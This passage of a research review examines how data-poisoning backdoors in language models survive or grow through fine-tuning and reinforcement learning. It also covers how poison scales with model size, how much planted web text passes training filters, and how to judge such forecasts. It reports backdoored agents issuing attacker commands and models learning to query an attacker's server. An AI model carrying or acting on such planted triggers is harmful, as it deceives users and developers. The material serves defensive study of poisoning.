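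Several attempts to build similarly persistent backdoors failed. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, these attempts used smaller models (around 13 billion parameters) and trained the backdoor on fewer samples. Either difference could explain the failures.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained five models to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger, all with 100% success. For some of the models, the normal answers in the backdoor training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. They tried to remove the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate, which were meant to force a larger change in how the model writes. They counted a backdoor as removed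 only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Parameters | Answers written after hidden reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Ordinary answers remove it | Pirate answers remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
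| 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

In both pairs of models that differ mainly in size, the smaller model kept the backdoor better, which is the opposite of the earlier finding. The researchers call this weak evidence. The two results may not conflict, because the original comparison across sizes covered only reinforcement learning. However, changing the optimiser reversed the outcome at 70 billion parameters, so comparing two sizes trained with different recipes could produce a trend in either direction.

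The learning rate of the clean training also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In the 70-billion-parameter models, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0003 cut the number of pirate training steps needed to remove the backdoor by a factor of more than ten. Counting only clean samples or steps can therefore make one model's backdoor look more persistent than another's when the difference is due to a lower learning rate.

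A backdoor can remain in a model even when its success rate is zero. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early in clean training and came back later, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. It also came back when they retrained the pirate models to write normally, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed it without erasing it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found no clear effect of model size in agents that fix software bugs. They planted a backdoor in three finished Qwen models, and all three issued a malicious command on 100% of the triggered tests. They then trained each model for 3,000 steps of clean SFT and 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

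| Parameters | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test inputs with one answer each, so a measured 8% is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The changes during reinforcement learning are small enough to be chance, but the drop during SFT is clear. In a harder test, with the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance.

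The 30-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the effect of size because it belongs to a newer model family than the other two and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Planting the backdoor had also damaged the model, which solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks beforehand and only 6.7% afterwards.

### An agent backdoor followed through every stage

The most complete measurements come from Hu and colleagues, who tested their three sizes of Qwen3 after every stage of training. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the planted behaviour was a specific command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The two triggers were ordinary text that could occur naturally in a user's request and a rare string inside material that accompanies the request.

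The researchers then turned every model into a command-line agent through three stages of clean training. SFT ran for five epochs on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line work and half general instructions, plus 15,000 safety examples. DPO ran for three epochs on about 9,400 pairs of safety answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning with GRPO, ran for ten epochs on 200 command-line tasks. GRPO samples a group of answers to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

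The table gives averages over three seeds, and the last column also gives the range across seeds. Pass@1 here is the share of all answers that contain the command.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 after pretraining | Pass@32 after SFT | Pass@32 after DPO | Pass@32 after GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
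| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Both measures rise with model size for both triggers. With the ordinary trigger, all three of the 4-billion-parameter runs ended above all three of the 1.7-billion-parameter runs. If size made no difference, that would happen one time in 20. The ordinary trigger's success grew 1.8-fold on Pass@32 and 4.7-fold on Pass@1 between those two sizes. The rare-string results are less certain, because the ranges for 1.7 and 4 billion parameters overlap.

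The backdoor's success rate was usually low after pretraining and much higher after clean SFT, whereas backdoors in other experiments faded. The researchers attribute this to the chat format used in the tests, which a base model doesn't learn until SFT, so the backdoor stays hidden until then. Scores before SFT did not reliably predict the final scores. With the ordinary trigger, the three 4-billion-parameter runs scored between 1.3% and 85% before SFT and between 84% and 98% after it.

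This also makes the trend with size difficult to explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training. But most of the difference between sizes had already appeared after SFT, the first stage at which the test worked properly, so larger models may have learned the association better during pretraining, kept more of it during SFT, or both.

The later stages give a cleaner comparison, because the agents have learned the format by then. From the end of SFT to the end of GRPO, average Pass@1 with the ordinary trigger went from 14.1% to 10.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 48.7% to 50.9% at 4 billion. With the rare string, it fell from 0.8% to 0.4% at 1.7 billion and from 2.2% to 1.8% at 4 billion. The larger model kept a greater share of its Pass@1 with both triggers, but the differences are small compared with the variation between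 seeds. The smaller models had also trained on more tokens per parameter, so size may not be the only cause.

How the poisoned documents presented the association mattered more than model size. At 4 billion parameters, with the same poison rate and the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 ended at 3.2% with a second style of document, compared with 92.7% with the first. A failed poisoning attempt with one style of document therefore doesn't show that a model of that size is safe.

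### The number needed to install and the number needed to keep

When Hu and colleagues cut the dose for the rare string from about 500,000 documents to 2,500, the final Pass@32 at 4 billion parameters fell from 20% to 1.4%. A run with 50,000 documents gave 0.8%. With one seed per dose, the difference between 1.4% and 0.8%, or about 14 and 8 prompts out of 1,000, could easily be due to chance. Pass@1 was 0.07% with 2,500 documents and 0.04% with 50,000. The command never appeared when the researchers gave these models the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor survived.

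They ran the 250-document dose five times, covering all three model sizes, and none of the finished agents produced the command in 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts. Yet 250 documents were enough for Souly and colleagues to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. Document length alone doesn't explain the difference, because 2,500 of the shorter documents had almost no effect, despite containing slightly more poisoned text in total than Souly and colleagues' 250.

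We therefore can't use the number of documents needed to install one behaviour to estimate the number needed for another to survive later training. A third experiment shows that the contrast also reflects more than what post-training removes. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish clearly survived SFT and DPO at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million of their 100 billion tokens.

| Study | Behaviour | Model tested | Poisoned tokens | Result |
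|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Base model | 420,000 | Trigger raises average perplexity by more than 200 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | After SFT and DPO | 1 million | Clear effect at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | Specific command | After SFT, DPO and GRPO | 500,000 | Command appears at least once on 1.4% of prompts |

Keeping a gibberish backdoor through later clean training may take no more than a few times the poisoned data needed to install it. Keeping a backdoor that outputs a specific command seems to take far more. One likely reason is that half of the agents' SFT data taught them which command to give for a task, which competed directly with the planted command, whereas ordinary chat data contains little about what to do after a string that triggers gibberish.

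The trigger also matters, so the low-dose results might have been different with ordinary text. The researchers tried 2,500 documents with that trigger only in the two smaller models, where no effect survived the later clean training.

The measures also differ in strictness. Almost any badly broken text raises perplexity, whereas the command has to contain the right address and instructions. And since the test of the base models was unreliable, nobody knows whether the 2,500 documents installed a weak backdoor or a strong one that post-training then erased.

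A simple formula shows how the two numbers could be related. Suppose that a backdoor's strength grows in proportion to the poison count, and that post-training leaves a share r of that strength. Then

N_keep = N_install / r

where N_install is the number of samples needed for a working backdoor before post-training and N_keep is the number needed for one afterwards. If 250 documents install the behaviour and post-training leaves a tenth of its strength, the attacker needs 2,500. Real backdoors don't grow in proportion to the poison count, so this is only a way to think about the problem. It does show that a constant N_install doesn't imply a constant N_keep. The second number stays constant across model sizes only if r does, and r depends on the behaviour and the post-training recipe as well as the model.

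The available runs don't establish how N_keep changes with scale. In the runs where the corpus grew with the model, 50,000 documents with the rare string gave a final Pass@32 of 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion, with one seed at each size. The 20.8% is higher than the result of any of the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs with ten times as many poisoned documents, which ended between 0.3% and 9.4%. The smaller corpus may explain some of this difference, but such a large reversal suggests that much of it was chance.

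### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Later training on clean data can also make a backdoor much stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor so weak that the behaviour appeared in only 0–0.2% of answers after SFT. Clean reinforcement learning then raised this rate to 40–98% on the training prompts and 13–30% on new kinds of question. The attacker had no access to the reinforcement learning data, the reward or the training software.

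The models in this experiment, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, had learned to send questions to an outside server that the attacker controlled. The server returned correct answers, so reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also rewarded sending questions to the server.

GRPO makes this effect strong on difficult tasks. It scores each answer by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

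Suppose a model gives four answers to a hard question. Three are wrong and earn 0, while the fourth uses the server, is right and earns 1. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training pushes the model towards the fourth. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero, so training on them doesn't push the model towards using the server.

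The behaviour can be too rare for an ordinary test to find but still common enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce. At the listed settings for Qwen3-8B, each step used 64 answers, four for each of 16 prompts. If one answer in 1,000 shows the behaviour, it will appear about nine times in the first 144 steps. A test with one answer to each of 500 prompts would miss it about 61% of the time.

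Lai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's rate stayed at 0% for the first 144 steps and then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. Someone who stopped after 100 steps would have concluded that reinforcement learning had no effect. Yet answers that used the server began to earn a higher advantage around step 80, so a few must have occurred by then. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to change earlier, at around step 40. In a replication with three seeds, its final rate on training prompts varied from 40% to 65%.

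Poisoning doses with similar effects before reinforcement learning can have very different effects after it. In another experiment, the server attached insecure code to its correct answers, and the researchers measured how often Qwen3-8B later wrote insecure code without contacting the server. With 80, 100 or 300 poisoned fine-tuning samples, the rate was between 4% and 6% at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end, it was 26%, 52% and 72% respectively. An unpoisoned model stayed at 2%, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause. The insecure code earned no reward, but the model learned it along with the correct answers, which were rewarded.

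Amplification did not occur over 600 steps in a more weakly poisoned copy of Qwen3-8B, and Lai and colleagues expect it only when the planted behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives. This may be why reinforcement learning changed so little in the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues. Their planted commands didn't help to solve the training tasks, and the tasks probably didn't contain the trigger, so training would have done little to reinforce or suppress the commands.

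How amplification changes with model size is unknown, because the two models differ in far more than size and Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable model solves more tasks unaided, so it has less to gain from outside help, which could weaken the effect. But developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, where a source of correct answers is still useful.

### Measuring persistence across sizes

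Testing whether the effect persists adds little compute to a pretraining experiment. Based on the hardware and training times that Hu and colleagues list, pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took about 1,700 GPU-hours, and the three stages of post-training together took about 100, or 6% as much. Researchers could post-train each poisoned base model several times with different seeds to see whether the large variation between runs arises in pretraining or afterwards.

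The dose that gives 50% success is the best basis for comparison here too, provided that researchers measure it both before and after post-training. Suppose it takes 150 poisoned documents to install a backdoor in a small model and 1,500 for the backdoor to survive post-training, while a large model takes 150 to install and 450 to survive. A test that stopped after pretraining would show no effect of model size, even though the backdoor survives in the large model with less than a third as much poison. Researchers should use the same post-training data for both models and test more than one learning rate at each size.

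The first measurement has to use a format that the base model can handle. For a chat or agent backdoor, researchers can briefly fine-tune the poisoned and unpoisoned base models on the format alone, then test them before the main post-training.

After that, they should test saved copies at increasing intervals, for example after 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 clean steps, because the effect can fade roughly logarithmically and backdoors can return. If the rate reaches zero, a further round of different clean training helps to show whether the backdoor has gone or is only suppressed. If the real system will go through reinforcement learning, the experiment needs to include it too, with similar tasks, rewards and tool access, and run long enough for a rare behaviour to have a chance of earning a reward.

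## Extrapolating to a production model, with a worked example

To forecast how a production model would respond to poisoned data, researchers train several smaller models in the same way, fit a curve to the results and extend it. They also need to test the curve on a model that wasn't used to fit it, because a curve can match every model in an experiment and still give a wrong prediction for the next size up.

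### The procedure

A forecaster first specifies the planted behaviour, the measure of success and the stage of training at which the model is tested. The forecaster also specifies the target model's parameter count, training tokens, data filtering and post-training, and whether the attacker controls a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data.

The next step is to train a series of models, for example four sizes, each with four times as many parameters as the last. They should share an architecture, a ratio of tokens to parameters and a post-training recipe. Three sizes are the minimum, but four are much better, because keeping the largest of three for the test leaves only two for the fit, and a straight line passes through any two points. A few extra runs with more clean data at one of the smaller sizes help to separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size.

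At each size, the researchers train models on several doses of poison and fit a dose–response curve. A common choice is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (D50/D)^k)

where D is the dose, D50 is again the dose that gives 50% success and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If D50 is 200 documents and k is 3, then 100 documents give 11% success and 400 give 89%. Because results vary so much between seeds, the uncertainty in D50 should come from refitting the curve with different selections of runs.

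The researchers then fit a trend to the D50 values from the smaller models and record a prediction and interval for the largest model before they train it. Afterwards they report the error as a ratio, so a prediction of 300 documents against a measured 450 is wrong by a factor of 1.5. They should also state the range of sizes, doses and training lengths tested, since the forecast has no direct support outside it.

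In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) added a data-quality term to the Chinchilla loss formula, trained models on data with different levels of injected noise, and checked the formula against results not used to fit it. The formula predicts loss, so it can't forecast a backdoor, but researchers could test trends from poisoning experiments in the same way.

### Trying the procedure on published results

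Two published series of results across model sizes show how such forecasts would have turned out. With the ordinary-text trigger, Hu and colleagues' finished agents gave the planted command in 0.7% of answers at 0.6 billion parameters and 10.9% at 1.7 billion. A straight line against the logarithm of size, fitted to only these two averages, predicts 19% at 4 billion. A power law predicts 104%, which is impossible. A logistic curve, which stays between 0% and 100%, predicts 56%, close to the measured 50.9%.

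That match is partly luck, because the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%, and the same logistic method would have predicted anything from 3% to 89% depending on which run it used. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested, but their models span less than a sevenfold range of sizes. They call it an open question whether persistence follows any known scaling law.

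The other series of models has five sizes. Graf and colleagues pretrained these models on data that included poison favouring one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. The table shows how far the poison shifted the models' preference, in percentage points, when it made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
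|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

A line fitted to the four smaller models predicts that the largest model will shift by −0.2 points after fine-tuning, and a power law predicts 0.7, but the measured shift was 2.6. These errors are no bigger than the noise. When the researchers presented the claims in two other formats, the largest model's shift was 2.2 points with one and −0.3 with the other. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the shift after fine-tuning didn't decline steadily with model size. At the highest dose, the larger models clearly kept less of the effect, but we can't tell from the data whether the effect levels off or disappears as models grow.

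The agent backdoor became stronger with model size in one ladder, while the company preference became weaker in the other. A size trend for one behaviour is therefore a poor basis for forecasting another.

### Why several curves fit the same points

Suppose researchers find a D50 of 150 documents at 0.6 billion parameters, 200 at 2.4 billion and 220 at 9.6 billion, with an error of about 25% in each. Suppose also that the training corpus grows in proportion to model size. The table shows three curves fitted to these invented figures, each extended to a model 100 times as large as the biggest one tested.

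| Curve | 0.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 9.6 billion | 960 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 150 | 200 | 220 | – |
| Constant | 190 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Logarithm of size | 155 | 190 | 225 | 340 |
| Power law, exponent 0.14 | 155 | 188 | 227 | 430 |

All three curves stay within about 27% of the measurements, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one. But at 960 billion parameters, the highest forecast is more than twice the lowest. The measurements do rule out the hypothesis that poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data, which would have meant 2,400 documents at 9.6 billion parameters and 240,000 at 960 billion.

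The uncertainty within one curve is larger than the difference between the curves. With 25% errors, the 95% interval for the power-law exponent runs from about −0.09 to 0.37. At four times the largest tested size, the forecast is 275 documents, uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. At 100 times the largest tested size, the forecast is 430 documents and the factor is four, giving a range of about 105 to 1,750.

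Even this interval assumes that the trend continues unchanged. Suppose instead that clean data slowly erodes the backdoor, and that the number of documents needed is

N = N₀ × x / (1 − e^(−x))

where N₀ is the number needed without erosion and x grows in proportion to the corpus. If x is 0.1 at the largest tested size, the number has risen by only 5%, far too little to notice. With 100 times as much data, x is 10 and the number is ten times N₀. More seeds at the same three sizes would barely help to detect this. A run on much more clean data would.

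Extending a curve to lower doses has the same problem. Halder and colleagues' simplified mathematical model has one exponent for plentiful data and another for scarce data, and in simulations the fitted exponent shifted gradually from one to the other. The researchers warn that their law for language models may not extend to arbitrarily small rates.

### What changes in production besides size

A production model usually trains on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues' extra runs covered roughly 10 to 40, whereas a model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would get 1,500. In Bordt and colleagues' contamination experiment, the advantage from repeated test questions vanished at 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which suggests that such long training could matter. For general damage, Halder and colleagues suggest that as training continues,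 the exponent drifts towards 0 in smaller models and above 1 in larger ones. If they are right, training a small model for longer doesn't reproduce what happens in a large one.

Many developers also end pretraining with a phase of selected, high-quality data, often called midtraining. Hu and colleagues list its effect on poison as unknown. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data, the German backdoor faded slowly, so a clean final phase would probably weaken a backdoor somewhat. But if some poison passes the stricter selection, the final phase could repeat it more often than the rest of pretraining did. Researchers could test both cases with little compute by running two final phases, one clean and one containing poison, from the same checkpoint of a poisoned model.

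A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few for each token, so its "size" can mean either its total parameters or the smaller number that are active. Souly and colleagues used dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In Zhan and colleagues' persistence experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, ended with nearly the same success rate as a dense 3-billion-parameter model. That would fit a trend based on active parameters, but the two models came from different families. A forecast for a mixture-of-experts model should therefore give two figures, one based on total parameters and one on active parameters. With an exponent of 0.14, a tenfold difference between the counts changes the predicted dose by a factor of about 1.4.

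Reinforcement learning can also run much longer in production than in experiments such as those by Hu and colleagues, so a short run can't rule out the late amplification that Lai and colleagues found.

### How much planted text reaches the training data

Laboratory studies usually put poison directly into the training set, but a developer's software discards most web pages before training. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text planted in comments on public web pages would remain after this filtering. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They replaced any comments they found with planted text in their own copies of the pages, without posting anything on real websites, and ran those copies through the open pipeline used to build the Dolma 3 dataset.

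| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

A share of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the text around the comments differed from page to page. The filters keep or reject whole pages, so a planted comment on an otherwise good page tends to get through. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time and altered pages 5.5%, a difference the researchers don't consider significant.

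Other routes and pipelines would give different figures. Text in automated advertisements never reached the training data, because it doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. The estimate for comments could be too high, since some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

Graf and colleagues combine their estimate with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. That combination is shaky because the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents in the gibberish experiment. This means 250 comments contain about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents. Each comment is also surrounded by ordinary writing.

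Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Gibberish poison, which has the lowest known dose, may therefore be among the easiest to filter out. A forecast for a production model needs separate estimates of how many poisoned samples the model must train on and what share of planted samples reaches training. That share depends on the pipeline and the type of poison, and experiments across model sizes can't measure it.

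### Auditing a claim about medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) reported that misinformation making up 0.001% of training tokens measurably increased harmful medical text in the models' output. They used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles averaging 600 tokens and mixed them into The Pile, a public collection of training text. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, and models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. Both sizes got about 25 tokens per parameter, slightly more than the Chinchilla ratio.

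People then judged whether the models' passages were harmful. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the main low-dose result, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The 100 billion total matches the larger model's token count.

The 4.8% increase is almost certainly in percentage points. If 10% of an unpoisoned model's passages were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would be a rise of only about half a percentage point. Detecting that would take more than 30,000 passages per model, and the researchers reviewed hundreds. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at this poison rate contained incorrect information, but this is the total error rate, so it doesn't show how much the poison added without a baseline for comparison.

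The supplement gives an average of 5,242 or 10,484 poisoned tokens in batches of about 1.05 million for the higher-dose experiments, so the 0.5% and 1% figures are shares of all training tokens. TechSpot instead describes them as shares of the relevant medical information. Most of the test prompts were short openings, such as the name of a treatment or vaccine followed by a word like "risks", although *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes them as adversarial. Some of the vaccine prompts invited negative answers, so the measured rate isn't the rate ordinary users would see.

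The next table lists the count, rate and exposures for each experiment. The smaller model's figures are based on the assumption that each run drew on the 50,000 false articles written for that run's medical field.

| | 1.3 billion parameters, lower dose | 1.3 billion parameters, higher dose | 4 billion parameters, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison rate (tokens) | 0.5% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Poisoned tokens | 157 million | 314 million | 1 million |
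| Poison count (articles) | Up to 50,000 | Up to 50,000 | About 2,000 |
| Exposures (articles) | About 260,000 | About 520,000 | About 2,000 |
| Average passes over each article | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Between the first and last columns, the rate falls 500-fold, the exposures about 130-fold and the count only 25-fold. The models also differ in topic and learning-rate schedule, so these runs can't show how the effect changes with size.

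Alber and colleagues nevertheless extrapolated to a larger model. In a passage that TechSpot quotes, they write that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles. This is 20 times their 2,000 articles for 20 times the data, so the estimate assumes that the attack needs a fixed share of the training data. If the attack needed a fixed number of articles, the estimate would still be 2,000, and if the number followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, it would be about 9,000. The extrapolation does keep the ratio of tokens to parameters nearly the same, at 29 for LLaMA 2 and 26 for the smaller model.

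A fixed share is the more plausible rule here, as it was for the company preference that Graf and colleagues studied, because the misinformation has no trigger and has to compete with accurate text about vaccines. But 40,000 is a guess about a base model, and it doesn't account for filtering or for how much of the effect would remain after post-training.

Alber and colleagues tried several remedies and found no significant reduction in harmful text. They added a cautious instruction or a retrieved medical abstract to the prompts of the model trained on 0.001% poison. They also took a model trained on 0.1% poison and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers for ten epochs. For the 0.001% model, this is weak evidence that the remedies fail. If the reviewers had read 500 passages per condition, with about 12% of them harmful, a remedy that removed half of the 4.8-point rise would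 have given a significant result only about a third of the time.

The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that one token of vaccine misinformation in 100,000 was enough to increase harmful text about vaccines in a 4-billion-parameter base model. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models scored about as well as the unpoisoned ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used, which is a reason to test larger models directly instead of relying on such benchmarks.

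The most informative extra run would train the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 2,000 poisoned articles with four times as much clean data. Harmful text would again rise by about 4.8 points if the effect depends on the number of poisoned articles, but by about 1.2 points if it is proportional to their share of the data. The comparison needs an unpoisoned model trained for equally long and about 1,800 reviewed passages from each model, which would give a standard error of roughly one point. The result would show whether the estimate for LLaMA 2 should be closer to 2,000 articles or to 40,000. A run at a new model size could not settle this if the corpus grew too.

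### A checklist for judging a paper

- What behaviour did the researchers measure, and did they test a base model or one that had completed post-training?
- How many distinct poisoned samples were there, what share of samples or tokens did they make up, and how many times did the model train on each?
- As the models grew, which of these quantities stayed fixed, and what else changed?
- Are there unpoisoned models with the same training, and results for each seed?
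- Is a percentage increase relative or in percentage points, and is it much larger than the differences between seeds?
- Did the researchers predict any result before measuring it, and how wrong was the prediction?
- How far is the target model from the largest one tested, in parameters, training tokens and tokens per parameter?
- Would the poison get through the target's data pipeline, and does its post-training include anything that could erase or reward the behaviour?
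- If a small model shows no effect, could it perform the behaviour when asked directly, and did the test use a format that it had learned?
- How large an effect could the null result have missed? No successes in 300 independent tests still allows a true rate of about 1%, and a single run says little about other seeds.
- Did the researchers raise the dose until the behaviour appeared? If they did, the small model gives a D50 to compare with larger ones. If they didn't, the result shows only that this dose failed in this model, and a larger model could still learn the behaviour from the same poison.
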